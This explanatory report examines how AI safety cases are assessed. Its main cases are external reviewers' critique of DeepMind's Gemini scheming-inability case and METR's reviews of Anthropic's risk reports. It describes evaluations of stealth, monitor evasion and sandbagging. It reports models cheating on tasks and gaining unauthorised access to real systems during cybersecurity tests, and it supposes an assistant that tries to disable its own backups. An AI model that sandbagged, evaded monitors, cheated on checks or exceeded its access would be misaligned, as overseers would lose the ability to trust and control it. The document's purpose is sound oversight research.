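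New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027 and will require large developers to publish safety frameworks and report critical safety incidents within 72 hours. Illinois's SB 315 goes further by requiring annual independent audits of large frontier developers, starting in 2028. The law firm Morrison Foerster described it in July 2026 as the first state law to require such audits.

| Rules | What the developer has to provide | Outside check |
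|---|---|---|
| EU Code of Practice | A framework, and a justification of each model's risks | Independent tests of the model, with exceptions |
| California, SB 53 | A published framework, and a report on each new frontier model | None required, but the developer must disclose any use of outside evaluators |
| New York, RAISE Act | A published framework, and reports of critical incidents | No annual independent audit |
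| Illinois, SB 315 | Duties similar to those in California and New York | Annual independent audit from 2028 |

None of these rules requires an independent assessor to accept a model's safety argument before the model is deployed. In the Illinois audits, an auditor who only checks whether a company followed its framework could give a clean report to a company whose framework is weak. Auditors could learn more by also asking whether the framework would have caught the most serious hazards.

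Even a demanding annual audit may come too late for a particular model. For example, Anthropic could publish two to four Risk Reports between audits. By the time an auditor found a flaw in the first report, people might already have used the model it covered for most of a year.

Regulators would also struggle to simply copy the older standards. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (Ziosi, Plueckebaum et al., 2026) points out that most AI-specific risk management standards predate frontier AI, and that scientists have not reached a stable consensus on its risks. A railway assessor can check a signalling system against detailed requirements that engineers have refined over decades, but an assessor of a frontier model often has to decide what the requirements should be, so the assessor's competence matters as much as their independence.

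## What did outside reviewers find in a Google DeepMind safety case?

In May 2025, Mary Phuong and colleagues at Google DeepMind published a safety case for Gemini 2.5 Pro. They argued that the model lacked the ability to cause severe harm by scheming, which means covertly pursuing its own aims. In April 2026, six outside reviewers led by Stephen Barrett published their assessment, *Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case*. DeepMind had left several requirements open, so the reviewers had to set some themselves, including what counts as severe harm.

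### DeepMind's argument

The top claim is that the model, as deployed inside the company, "could not cause severe harm even if it was misaligned". DeepMind doesn't try to prove that the model has good aims, which would be much harder. It argues from two claims that the model's aims would make no difference:

- **The necessity claim:** to cause severe harm, a misaligned model needs both top human-level stealth (the ability to get around oversight unnoticed) and at least basic situational awareness (the ability to work out and use relevant facts about its own deployment).
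- **The inability claim:** Gemini 2.5 Pro lacks that level of stealth, or lacks sufficient situational awareness.

If both are true, the top claim follows, just as a burglar who needs both a key and an alarm code can't get in if he is missing either one.

DeepMind supports the necessity claim with three threats, in which a model might sabotage code, research or human decisions. For stealth, it argues by comparison with employees that ordinary oversight has historically stopped all but the most skilled people from sabotaging or taking over the company. If the company watches its models at least as closely as its staff, a model would need to be as stealthy as those people. For situational awareness, DeepMind cites expert consensus.

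The inability claim rests on five tests of stealth and eleven of situational awareness. Google's *Gemini 3 Pro Frontier Safety Framework Report* (2025) describes two of them. In "Strategic Rule Breaking", the model works as a customer support agent and can close tickets faster by breaking the rules, but another system occasionally checks for violations and penalises them. To score well, the model has to work out when it can break the rules without being caught. In "Max Tokens", the task requires a longer answer than a settings file allows, so the model has to notice the limit and change the file. DeepMind concluded that Gemini 2.5 Pro did worse than people on the stealth tests and failed the awareness tests.

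The reviewers listed 20 defeaters, or reasons that DeepMind's argument might fail, and credit DeepMind with having already noted ten of them. Some of those ten concern oversight. A model might write code too advanced for people to follow, act too fast for them to intervene, or have more opportunities to cause harm than any employee. The company might also watch it less closely, because staff can't read so much AI-written code or because oversight costs money. Others concern the tests, which may be too hard or too specific to show what the model could do in practice. The model may also have performed below its real ability, and the human scores used for comparison are few and noisy. DeepMind considered these defeaters important but expected the case to hold in the near future, including for immediate successors within four months.

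### How the review worked

The reviewers each spent about one day a week on the case for three months, or about four person-months in total. They had experience in safety engineering, AI governance, machine learning and AI testing, but some had never worked on a safety case. Bloomfield helped design and write up the review, so the review is not an independent test of Assurance 2.0.

The reviewers had little contact with DeepMind. Before the project began, Phuong clarified what the top claim was meant to cover, and near the end DeepMind had a chance to comment on a draft. Otherwise the reviewers worked from published documents.

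Each reviewer read the case alone and wrote down doubts before the group discussed it. Together, these first lists contained many of the problems that the group developed further over the next six weeks. The reviewers who knew most about AI, AI testing and safety assurance spotted the most problems.

### What the claim covers

The reviewers could not tell what the safety case was for. The model card, Google's published description of the model, cites the case, but version 3.0 of Google's *Frontier Safety Framework*, from September 2025, describes the company's thresholds for misalignment as exploratory and "intended for illustration only". The reviewers thought of 14 possible purposes, from supporting the deployment decision to heading off regulation.

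DeepMind's paper doesn't define "severe harm". Another DeepMind paper describes it as incidents that significantly harm humanity and leaves the threshold to society. The reviewers replied that society has reached no consensus, so DeepMind has to say what scale of harm its case covers. They used their own threshold for a single incident: losses above $1 billion, more than 100 deaths, or thousands of casualties.

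DeepMind also did not make clear which system it meant. It treats the system roughly as a model that receives a prompt and produces an output while people watch. The reviewers drew up a fuller description with 11 components, including the model's memory, tools and permissions, the software that monitors it and the people who can stop it. They said DeepMind's tests examine only the model. "Internal deployment" might mean deployment within DeepMind or across all of Google, which has about 185,000 employees and makes software that billions of people use.

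The reviewers also asked when the case would expire. DeepMind's four-month limit isn't tied to anything measurable. Meanwhile, the company is trying to make its models better at planning and at understanding their surroundings. These abilities are useful in a product, but they are close to the ones the safety case depends on the model lacking.

Finally, the top claim is broader than the argument. It covers severe harm of any kind, but DeepMind's paper mostly discusses severe harm through scheming. The reviewers understood from DeepMind that the broad wording was deliberate, because DeepMind assumed oversight would prevent severe harm whether or not the model was scheming. They therefore had good reason to test the claim against ordinary accidents. In one of their scenarios, an engineer lets a coding agent change the settings of a system close to live services. The changes pass the automatic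 checks and a colleague approves them. Later, a normal change in traffic sets off a chain of failures that cuts off hospitals and payment companies using Google's cloud. This could happen without the model having stealth, situational awareness or bad aims.

### Does severe harm require great stealth?

DeepMind's comparison with employees depends on the claim that people under ordinary oversight cannot cause severe harm. In the diagram of its argument, DeepMind says that "threat modelling and examples" support this, but the reviewers found only a short paragraph of reasoning. They then looked for real events that contradict the claim.

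On 19 July 2024, the security company CrowdStrike released a faulty update that crashed 8.5 million Windows computers. The reviewers cite an estimate of at least $2 billion in losses in the UK alone. On 1 August 2012, the trading firm Knight Capital installed faulty software that sent more than four million orders to the stock market in 45 minutes and cost the firm over $460 million. In both cases, access to an important system and a failure of the normal checks were enough to cause the damage without any stealth.

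The CrowdStrike example is the stronger of the two, because Knight Capital's loss is less than half of the reviewers' threshold for severe harm. Both examples are relevant to DeepMind's argument about sabotage, even though they were honest mistakes. If a harmful update can get through the checks by accident, an employee or a model could submit a similar one on purpose and make it look like a mistake. That takes some cunning, but probably not the stealth of the world's best saboteurs. The reviewers also mention the French bank Société Générale, which lost about €4.9 billion in 2008 after a trader hid unauthorised bets. That case is closer to scheming because the trader deliberately deceived his employer, but his success suggests considerable stealth.

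These examples refute the statement that people under ordinary oversight cannot cause severe harm. They don't show that the oversight of Gemini inside Google was weak. DeepMind could have made a narrower claim about its own checks, but then it would have had to describe them and show that they work.

The reviewers also found the evidence about situational awareness weak. DeepMind cites two works for the view that severe harm requires such awareness. One, by Ajeya Cotra, supports the idea that deliberate scheming takes some awareness, but doesn't establish how much. The other, by Richard Ngo and colleagues, also discusses failures that require none, such as a model exploiting flaws in how its trainers reward it. A model also may not need to work out its situation itself, because its instructions might describe the company's network or an employee might give it more access than it needs.

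Two of the reviewers' defeaters are that a model with only stealth, or only awareness, could still cause severe harm. The reviewers recommend that DeepMind argue that the model has neither ability, not just that it lacks at least one. This would answer those two defeaters, but not the coding-agent accident, which requires neither ability.

### How much the tests show

Two reviewers graded how strongly the test results support DeepMind's claims:

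| What DeepMind has to show | Stealth | Situational awareness |
|---|---|---|
| The tests capture the ability that matters. | Moderate support | Weak support |
| The model does badly on the tests. | Moderate support | Moderate support |
| The model lacks the ability in real use. | Weak support | Weak support |

The grades are lower in the last row because the model's failures have other explanations. A model with long-term memory might learn about its situation over many sessions, but most of the awareness tests last only one. A model might also fail because it is bad at using tools or gives up easily.

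The reviewers also counted only about three distinct tests among the eleven awareness tests. In nine of them, the model has to work out that it can finish the task only by changing a settings file, so it could fail all nine because it didn't open that file. The other two involve repairing a broken tool and finding information in logs.

The reviewers gave more weight to two of the stealth tests. One requires the model to do something forbidden and then remove the traces, and the other requires it to express forbidden content in words that an automatic monitor won't catch. A very stealthy model should do well on both, so Gemini 2.5 Pro's poor results are some evidence that it isn't very stealthy. The reviewers were less consistent about two other tests, in which a model has to find a gap in its oversight or push a person towards a bad decision. In one appendix they describe the results as hardly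 informative about stealth, but in another they count them as weak evidence against DeepMind's claim. Readers could easily disagree about how much weight these results deserve.

Sandbagging (underperforming on purpose) is a particular problem for tests of situational awareness, because a model would have to recognise a test to fail it deliberately, and that recognition is a form of situational awareness. By treating the failures as genuine, DeepMind assumes part of what the tests are supposed to show. The reviewers had no evidence that Gemini 2.5 Pro sandbagged, but they objected that DeepMind acknowledged the possibility without giving a reason to rule it out.

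DeepMind treated its other defeaters the same way. It didn't estimate the risk from any of them or explain why the risk was acceptable. Under Assurance 2.0, they are open defeaters, not residual doubts, so the case is incomplete.

### The three counter-cases

The reviewers combined many of these objections into three counter-cases, all meant to show that DeepMind hasn't justified its conclusion.

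**The tests cannot support the conclusion.** The reviewers give six separate arguments for this counter-case and consider any one of them enough if it is strong. The arguments concern, among other things, the possibility of sandbagging, the narrowness of the awareness tests and DeepMind's almost total reliance on one kind of evidence. The reviewers add that testing from outside cannot demonstrate the very low failure rates that engineers expect of systems that can cause severe harm.

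**Human oversight may not work as DeepMind assumes.** Models act faster than people, and many copies of a model can make the same mistake at once. Tired or hurried staff may approve work they don't understand. In DeepMind's decision-sabotage test, models swayed people's decisions undetected 35–56% of the time. Google also uses AI to write and maintain software, which could include the tools that monitor its models. A model could make a small change that makes a security scanner skip certain files, and a later, more capable model could exploit the gap.

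**A safety case should cover the company's practices as well as product tests.** DeepMind's case includes little about how the company controls updates, protects its tests from tampering, trains its safety staff or resists commercial pressure. If the company doesn't control updates, for example, test results for one version may not apply to the next.

### Which findings damage the argument?

The reviewers deliberately used the standards for a deployment decision, and they acknowledged that the gaps reflect the state of the whole field. Some of their criticism is too demanding for a research paper. Phuong and colleagues didn't need a hazard log, a numerical risk target or an account of the company's safety culture to test whether a model is stealthy. The third counter-case therefore mainly shows that their paper could not justify deployment by itself. The reviewers also found that the diagram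 broke several rules of Claims-Arguments-Evidence notation. Some of these faults are minor, but the missing side-claims leave gaps in the reasoning.

Other findings would matter even if nobody had planned to deploy the model. The argument rests on the necessity claim, and DeepMind supports the part about stealth with a comparison that the CrowdStrike outage undermines. The awareness tests cover too little to show that the model lacks awareness in general. The top claim is broader than the evidence. DeepMind could narrow it to fit, but it would then no longer rule out severe accidents.

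In November 2025, Google used the same argument for Gemini 3 Pro, which also weakened the defence that this was only research. Outside testers had found that the model had a substantial tendency towards strategic deception in certain limited circumstances. Google replied that severe harm was very unlikely because the model was "insufficiently capable of stealth and situational awareness". Although Google officially attached no acceptance criteria to these tests and based its approval of the model on thresholds for other dangerous abilities, it still used the argument to dismiss a worrying result.

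### Later versions of the case

DeepMind does not appear to have published a reply to the review, but Google has changed its approach since the original paper. Gemini 3 Pro passed three of the eleven awareness tests and one of the four stealth tests. Google judged this still below its threshold because the model did not consistently improve on Gemini 2.5 Pro. One of the model's clearest gains was on the "read logs" test, which appears to be one of the few that don't involve changing a settings file. Google ran the tests on a similar earlier version and expected the final model to perform about the same. The reviewers question this kind of assumption in their third counter-case, although Google had checked that the final version was not materially more capable.

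Version 3.1 of Google's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) came out shortly before the review, so it cannot be a response to it. It makes the stealth and awareness threshold a formal part of Google's process. Once a model reaches the threshold, Google will regularly assess the remaining risk, including the risk from using the model internally for sensitive work such as building security systems. The framework also answers one of the reviewers' questions by defining internal deployment as release to Google employees. It still sets no threshold for severe harm.

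Under the new rules, a model that reaches none of Google's thresholds counts as an acceptable risk because it "should not possess the capabilities" needed to contribute substantially to serious harm. The inability argument therefore still matters for these models, but Google requires a safety case only at higher thresholds. For misalignment, those thresholds concern how far a model can speed up or automate AI research. In August 2026, Barrett and colleagues wrote that companies building products on frontier models would benefit from safety cases for those models, but that developers do not currently make them available.

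Google has also begun to report other kinds of evidence. Its *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) has a section on AI control, which means limiting the harm a model could do even if it had bad aims. The report also covers deliberate underperformance in tests related to chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons.

### What the reviewers would do differently

Two reviewers graded the evidence but made little direct use of the grades. Numbers would not have helped, because the main disagreement was about whether the tests measured the right abilities. The group decided not to assess confidence in the top claim because the argument supporting it was incomplete. With more time, they might have developed one of their early doubts, that DeepMind had considered only whether the model could scheme and not whether it was likely to.

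The reviewers spent much of their time producing material that they would normally expect from the developer, such as the description of the system and the list of routes to harm. With closer contact with DeepMind, they could have rejected the case early, asked for the missing documents and examined the tests later. They still saw some value in doing this work themselves, because it helped them understand the system and kept them from simply adopting DeepMind's view of it.

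### What verdict do the findings support?

The reviewers found important gaps but did not choose among the three verdicts in Bloomfield and Rushby's template. Their findings best support the verdict that the case is insufficient to make a judgement. A verdict of "adequately safe" is not justified while the necessity claim is in doubt and DeepMind's own defeaters are unresolved. A verdict of "unsafe" would require evidence that Gemini 2.5 Pro was likely to cause severe harm. The reviewers described plausible ways the model could cause harm but did not show that it would do so in any of those ways.

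An assessor could accept a much smaller claim, that Gemini 2.5 Pro did not reliably show the stealth and awareness that DeepMind's 16 tests measure. To support a broader claim, DeepMind would have to specify the deployment and show that its oversight works there. For example, it could have a team submit harmful changes disguised as honest mistakes and count how many get past the normal checks. If most got through, a model would need far less stealth than DeepMind assumed, so its poor results on the stealth tests would offer little reassurance.

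## Can an assessor accept the conclusion and reject the argument?

The reviewers of DeepMind's safety case found gaps in the argument but took no position on whether Gemini 2.5 Pro was safe. The evaluation organisation METR has judged both the argument and the risk in its reviews of Anthropic's risk reports. It reviewed five arguments between October 2025 and November 2026 and agreed each time that the risk was low, but it sometimes rejected Anthropic's reasons.

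An assessor can accept the conclusion and reject the argument, because a true claim can have a bad argument behind it. Suppose the coding assistant's trial is worthless because the testers logged only the tasks that went well. The assessor knows that another company has used the same version on live systems for a year without losing data, so she still believes H1, the claim that the risk of destroyed data is acceptably low. She has to judge both whether the system is safe enough and whether the case shows that it is. A verdict of "adequately safe" would leave out the worthless trial, while "insufficient to judge" would leave out what she knows about the other company.

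### An argument that mostly held

Anthropic published its first report of this kind in October 2025, as practice for the affirmative cases that its policy might later require. Bowman, Wagner and colleagues (2025) called *Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* a "risk report" rather than a "safety case" because they were describing the existing risk, not arguing that the company had reached a risk level fixed in advance. They looked at the risk that Claude Opus 4 and Opus 4.1 would act on their own in ways that contribute significantly to a later catastrophe. They concluded that this "sabotage risk" was very low but not completely negligible for both models.

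Anthropic examined nine routes to such a catastrophe, including hidden flaws planted in code to help a future model. It also relied on three general claims about Opus 4: the model was unreliable on complex tasks that take more than tens of minutes, could not reliably hide its reasoning during complex tasks, and was unlikely to have dangerous goals that persist across conversations.

For METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025), Anthropic provided the unredacted report, a draft of an internal review and sample data from its tests of the model's behaviour. METR also listed the assumptions its judgement would depend on and asked Anthropic whether each was true. One was that nobody had trained the model in a way that would quietly reduce a dangerous ability. METR then sought interviews with employees who had not seen Anthropic's answers, to check for misrepresentations.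 It had interviewed only one when it finished the review, and noticed no substantial inconsistencies.

Models like Opus 4 write out their reasoning before they act, and people read it for signs of bad intentions. This works less well if training has penalised the model for what it wrote in its reasoning, because the model may learn to leave the worrying parts out. Anthropic first told METR that its training had put negligible pressure of this kind on the model. When METR asked for details, Anthropic looked again, found that the pressure might not have been negligible, and revised parts of the report. METR probably would not have discovered this just by reading the report closely.

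Three significant objections remained in the published review. A model might learn to pursue a bad goal without ever writing about it. It might also learn to recognise tests without writing about that, which would make good test results less reassuring. Anthropic had also not explained how it judged the difficulty of some kinds of sabotage, such as poisoning the training data of future models. METR still agreed with the conclusion and with Anthropic's assessment of all nine routes. It thought the evidence as a whole was rigorous enough, and took some further reassurance from the model's limited abilities and from experience with earlier models.

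Daniel Ziegler and Evan Hubinger reviewed the report inside Anthropic, for a team whose job is to stress-test such arguments. According to Bowman and colleagues, the two reviewers, like METR, agreed with the report's assessment of the level of risk but doubted some of its reasoning and evidence. METR received a draft of the internal review soon after starting its own, so the agreement between the two reviews is weaker confirmation than it would be if they had been fully independent.

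### When the assessor supplies the missing reason

In March 2026 METR again agreed with Anthropic, this time for reasons that depended less on Anthropic's argument. Anthropic had claimed that the risk of a catastrophe substantially enabled by Claude Opus 4.6's misaligned actions was very low but not negligible. Anthropic again shared the unredacted report and a draft internal review for METR's *Review of the Anthropic Sabotage Risk Report*, and answered more than two dozen questions.

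METR disputed two important parts of the argument. Anthropic had claimed that Opus 4.6 was very unlikely to be able to hide misaligned goals from the company's tests. METR marked its view of that claim as "uncertain", because models can probably recognise artificial scenarios and because it knew of some minor bad behaviour that the tests had missed. While measuring how long a task Opus 4.6 could handle, METR had caught it cheating in 19 attempts, compared with 5 for the previous model. The setup and the checks for cheating were not identical for the two models.

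METR also found little evidence that the model's abilities were limited. Anthropic relied mainly on a survey in which none of 16 employees believed the model could become a drop-in replacement for an entry-level researcher within three months. But three had at first said this was likely, and two had said it was already possible. All five changed their answers after someone followed up with them, which METR thought might have pressured them.

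METR acknowledged that it was more confident because the public had already used Opus 4.6 for weeks without major incidents or dramatic demonstrations of new abilities. Its agreement therefore rested partly on evidence from after the release.

METR went further in its May *Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section in the Anthropic Risk Report*, which used new non-public material and some left over from the March review. Anthropic's February 2026 Risk Report had claimed that there was very little risk of a catastrophe from Opus 4.6 or a less capable Anthropic model automating research and development in any field. METR wrote that it did not think "the report adequately supports its conclusion".

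Anthropic had again relied on an internal survey. METR objected to the small sample, the coarse questions and the way Anthropic framed them, and noted that its own research had shown how hard it is to get well-calibrated answers to such surveys. Anthropic had also counted one missing answer as a "no" and overlooked the possibility that AI could greatly speed up AI research before automating all of it.

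METR would probably have disagreed with the conclusion based on the report's evidence alone. It agreed because later evidence indicated that Opus 4.6 could not do research and development in key fields. METR's own tests had suggested this, and nobody had publicly reported the model automating any such field.

The May review states both judgements more clearly than the earlier ratings could. In October 2025 and March 2026, METR called a flaw "critical" only if it made METR disagree with the report's main conclusion. On that scale, an assessor who believes the conclusion for other reasons will never find a critical flaw, however bad the argument is. A better question, which METR asked in May, is whether someone who had only the report should accept its conclusion.

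### What changed after the challenges

Anthropic revised its reports in response to METR's criticism. An earlier draft of METR's October 2025 review listed 6 significant and 17 minor issues, and the final version listed 3 significant and 9 minor ones, some of them new. After Anthropic revised the Opus 4.6 report in March, METR dropped another 2 significant and 6 minor issues. For example, Anthropic had argued as if misalignment would come mainly from reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from rewards, but METR had pointed out that it could also come from earlier stages of training.

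Revising a report doesn't make the model safer, so a shorter list of issues mainly means a better argument. METR advises people to read its reviews of the original versions of both 2026 reports that Anthropic revised. Those reviews give a better idea of how well the company argues without outside help. But reviewers' challenges can also improve later models. Bowman and colleagues write that drafting the pilot report and working with the reviewers led Anthropic to substantially revise its threat models, and supported changes in training meant to make models' written reasoning more faithful and easier to monitor.

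Some of the new information supported the conclusion while weakening trust in the argument. Anthropic had reported that Opus 4.6 was much better than earlier models at completing suspicious side tasks without attracting attention. It then told METR privately that the experiments had methodological problems and that the model was probably worse at this than reported. METR became slightly less worried about the model's abilities but slightly more worried that other experiments in the report had undetected errors. An assessor who gave only one verdict would have had to weigh these two effects against each other.

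METR also dropped a few objections because of explanations Anthropic gave in private. One was about why Opus 4.6 was more willing than earlier models to help with AI safety research. Readers of the review can see that the explanation satisfied METR, but they can't judge it for themselves.

### Agreement that may not last

Anthropic published its next Risk Report on 14 August 2026, covering the period up to 15 July. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* reports that the company rated the risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment as low, up from very low in February. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) divides the argument into eight claims. The first is that the models are unlikely to have strong covert capabilities, and the third is that severe misalignment in a model's general behaviour is very unlikely to have gone unnoticed.

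Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026), in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, assessed this argument for METR in October. They describe their review as relatively lightweight and based it solely on the internal version of the report. Their best guess was that the risk was low, mainly because the models' abilities were limited. They gave much less credit to Anthropic's safeguards and alignment training, and called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment". They were also not confident that Anthropic's methods would detect a higher risk if there were one. Material that Anthropic withheld from the public version made them think its monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested.

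A judgement that depends on limited abilities may not hold for the next model. In its list of limitations, Anthropic acknowledges that models might have stronger covert capabilities than it believes, and that the relevant abilities might change suddenly as models grow. In either case, METR would lose its main reason for agreeing with the conclusion, and METR says the safeguards and alignment evidence are not yet strong enough to replace that reason.

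The abilities are also growing faster. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) estimates that Anthropic's models are improving on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as they did between March 2024 and October 2025. METR had much more access for this assessment, including extensive non-public data, than Jurkovic and colleagues had for theirs.

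METR used the same access for its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), published on the same day in November. METR agreed that the catastrophic risk from the models of 15 July was low, but thought it plausible that they had already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold for automated research. Anthropic could therefore have been right about the current danger but wrong about how close it was to the next one. A chief executive who read only that METR agreed would have missed the possible threshold crossing, which was the more urgent finding.

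The five reviews don't form a simple trend, because they cover different models and claims, and METR's access varied. For example, Jurkovic and colleagues might have given a firmer verdict, in either direction, if they had seen more of the underlying evidence.

### What to do with two verdicts

The assessor's answers to the two questions can combine in four ways. In the first column below, "no" means that the assessor either thinks the system is unsafe or doesn't know whether it is safe.

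| Does the assessor believe that the system is safe enough? | Does the case show it? | What the decision-maker should do |
|---|---|---|
| Yes | Yes | Deploy if cost and other considerations allow it, but only the version and the use that the case covers. |
| Yes | No | Treat the case as failed. Get the assessor's other reasons in writing and have someone challenge them before relying on them. |
| No | It seems to | Wait. Treat the assessor's reason as a defeater and find the part of the case that it affects. |
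| No | No | Do not deploy. If there is evidence of danger, change the system before working on the case. |

METR's October 2025 review comes closest to the first row. Anthropic had specified which later models its conclusion would cover, and METR agreed only for those, so even in this case the decision-maker would have had to keep track of the verdict's conditions.

The May review belongs in the second row. People were already using Opus 4.6 by then, and withdrawing a model that METR believed posed very little risk would have greatly disrupted its users for little gain in safety. It made sense to keep the model in use, improve the argument and not count the old model in the next one's favor. Before a launch, the decision-maker has less reason to rely on a failed case. If the company is about to connect the coding assistant to its live systems, it can usually wait a week to find out whether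 the other company's experience applies. Programmers could use the assistant on the copy in the meantime.

None of METR's five reviews belongs in the third row. Suppose every step in the coding assistant's case looks sound, but an engineer at another company tells the assessor that the same version once tried to disable its own backups. If that makes the assessor doubt C, the claim that the assistant is acceptably safe, she should also stop saying that the case establishes C. One of the case's premises may be false, most likely W, the side-claim that the case covers all the hazards. Or the company may have defined "acceptably safe" so loosely that C is true even though the assistant is too dangerous to use. The decision-maker shouldn't dismiss the assessor's concern just because she can't yet say which step is wrong.

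The reviewers of DeepMind's case belong in the fourth row because they rejected the argument and did not say the model was safe.

### May outside evidence rescue a case?

The best reason to use evidence from outside the case is that the decision is about the system. If METR had considered only Anthropic's report in May, it would probably have disagreed with a claim that it had good reason to believe. Developers don't always include the best evidence for their own claims, and an assessor who ignores it could keep people from using a safe system. Evidence from real use also avoids some of the problems with trials, since it comes from the actual system doing the actual work.

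Assessors already use outside evidence against safety cases, as the DeepMind reviewers did with the CrowdStrike outage. They can fairly hold outside evidence in favour to a higher standard, because the developer has to show that the system is safe. An outside objection only needs to raise a serious doubt, while outside support has to be strong enough to fill the gap in the case.

Weeks of use without a major incident may not be strong enough evidence that a model is safe. Suppose a dangerously misaligned model has a 20% chance of causing an incident in its first few weeks, and people would notice half of those incidents. Even if the model were dangerous, there would be a 90% chance that nobody noticed an incident in that time. An assessor who started out 50% confident that the model was safe should therefore become only about 53% confident. A model that was waiting for a better opportunity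 would be even less likely to reveal that it was dangerous.

The lack of reports that Opus 4.6 had automated a field of research is better evidence, because anyone who had managed it would have had good reasons to announce it. If there were an 80% chance that someone would have reported this by May if the model could do it, the absence of reports would raise an assessor's confidence that the model lacked the ability from 50% to 83%. METR also had its own test results, so its outside evidence was stronger for the model's abilities than for its behaviour.

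An incident can also go undetected for months. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes four occasions on which its models gained unauthorised access to other organisations' real systems during cybersecurity tests. The models had been told that they were in a simulation without internet access, but a configuration mistake had given them access. One incident took place in January 2026 and involved an early version of Opus 4.6. Anthropic's first search, of roughly 141,000 transcripts, missed it. The company found it only in August, after coming across more transcripts while gathering material for METR.

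Anthropic then searched about 481 million transcripts and found no other incident as severe. The January incident happened during testing, so it doesn't contradict what METR wrote in March about public use. But METR finished its March and May reviews without knowing about the incident, which would have been relevant to both the model's behaviour and the company's ability to notice problems.

Evidence from after a launch is also unavailable when a developer decides whether to launch. The quiet weeks after the release of Opus 4.6 suggest, at most, that Anthropic's decision turned out well, not that the company had good enough reasons at the time. If assessors forget this, a developer could release a series of models on weak arguments, pointing to the lack of disasters each time, until it released one that could cause serious harm if the argument was wrong.

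Outside evidence may also be secret. In November, METR could publish its main conclusions about risk, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative, saying that publishing it could help other developers move faster. METR listed the important evidence that it could and could not discuss, and said that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations. People outside the two organisations therefore know that evidence is missing but can't judge whether METR interpreted it correctly.

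Cotra (2026), in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, argues that people can't develop safety standards if they have to rely on opaque judgement. She worries that talk of "verifying" and "auditing" is premature, because AI companies don't yet make structured, standardised claims about risk and there are no settled methods for testing such claims. Her argument applies even if METR's judgement is excellent, because other assessors can't learn from reasoning they can't see.

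A company's power to block publication adds to the problem. Anthropic had the right to veto METR's March and October 2026 reviews. It blocked neither, and both contain serious criticism, but the public never sees a review that a company blocks. In March, METR was allowed to say publicly throughout the process that it was reviewing the report, which would have made a veto harder to hide. METR wants companies to be able only to redact future reviews, not block them.

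The best solution is to let outside evidence change the assessor's view of the system immediately, but to count it in the case's favour only once someone has written it in. For the coding assistant, the developer would add the other company's year of use as evidence for H1, along with a side-claim that the two companies use the assistant in similar ways. A reviewer could then ask what permissions the assistant had there. If it could never delete live data at the other company, the clean year is weak evidence of what it would do with that permission here. The assessor might have missed this if she had only considered the evidence privately.

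Confidential evidence can go into a private version of the case, where a second assessor with the same access can challenge it.

An assessor can also set the developer's argument aside and study the risk directly. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* assesses misalignment risks from AI agents used inside Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI. This is a good way to learn about a risk that the companies have argued about badly or not at all. But METR is then making its own argument about safety, and someone else has to look for that argument's defeaters.

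## Does looking for defeaters lead to better judgements?

Psychologists have tested several tasks that resemble a search for defeaters. People who must write down reasons against their own answer usually become less overconfident, but the benefit depends heavily on the exact task. The evidence from real safety cases is mostly engineers' reports on their own projects.

### Writing down reasons against an answer

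Koriat, Lichtenstein and Fischhoff (1980), in *Reasons for Confidence*, cite research in which people were right only about 75% of the time when they were 90% sure of an answer, and about 80% of the time when they were certain. They suspected that people mainly look for reasons to support the answer they have already chosen, and ran two experiments to test this.

In the first experiment, 68 volunteers answered general-knowledge questions, such as whether the Sabines were part of ancient India or ancient Rome, and gave the probability that each answer was right. For ten of the questions, they first wrote down every reason they could think of for and against both answers. In the second experiment, 200 volunteers chose an answer and then wrote one reason that supported it, one that contradicted it, or one of each. The table shows their overconfidence, their average stated probability minus the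 percentage of answers they got right.

| What people wrote | Overconfidence without writing reasons | Overconfidence after writing reasons |
|---|---|---|
| All reasons for and against both answers | 9.1 points | 2.8 points |
| One supporting reason | 9.8 points | 9.4 points |
| One contradicting reason | 7.4 points | 5.2 points |
| One reason of each kind | 6.7 points | 5.7 points |

Writing a supporting reason made almost no difference, presumably because people think of those anyway. The fall from 7.4 to 5.2 points among people who wrote only a contradicting reason could be due to chance, but a finer measure, which compares confidence with accuracy at each level of confidence, improved significantly for them. That measure didn't improve significantly when people wrote one reason of each kind, and their contradicting reasons were often just qualifications of the supporting ones. Assessors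 may therefore judge a case better if they search for defeaters separately instead of listing its strengths and weaknesses side by side.

Even people who had listed reasons against an answer seemed to ignore them when deciding how sure to be. In the first experiment, confidence in an answer rose with the strength of the main reason for it (a correlation of 0.66) but was almost unrelated to the strength of the main reason against it (−0.02). An assessor could likewise record many defeaters and then base the verdict on the supporting evidence alone. Assurance 2.0 makes this harder, because it treats the top claim as unsupported while any defeater beneath it is open.

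It is also unclear whether the volunteers became better at telling right answers from wrong ones or just less confident in general. They got 66.9% of answers right after listing all the reasons and 62.9% when they didn't, but the difference was not statistically significant. An assessor who becomes more doubtful about every safety case will accept fewer bad ones but also reject more good ones.

Another important difference between trivia questions and safety cases is that the volunteers could use only what they already knew, whereas an assessor can investigate, for example by examining the network that the coding assistant uses.

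### When the technique works and when it fails

*Reasons for Confidence* is more than 45 years old, but later researchers have tested similar techniques on other tasks. *How Can Debiasing Research Aid Efforts to Reduce Discrimination?*, a review of this research, describes considering the opposite or an alternative as "a widely successful debiasing strategy".

Looking for defeaters has helped experts make better judgements. Mussweiler, Strack and Pfeiffer studied anchoring, in which people's estimates shift towards a number they have just seen. Experts in a real-world setting were less affected by the number after listing arguments against it. A developer's claim that the risk is "one in a million" could anchor an assessor's estimate in the same way.

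However, the benefit can be small. In *The power of past performance in multidimensional supplier evaluation and supplier selection*, researchers gave people a favourable first impression of a supplier. Considering the opposite reduced their stated likelihood of using that supplier again from about 74% to 68%, but left some of their other ratings unchanged.

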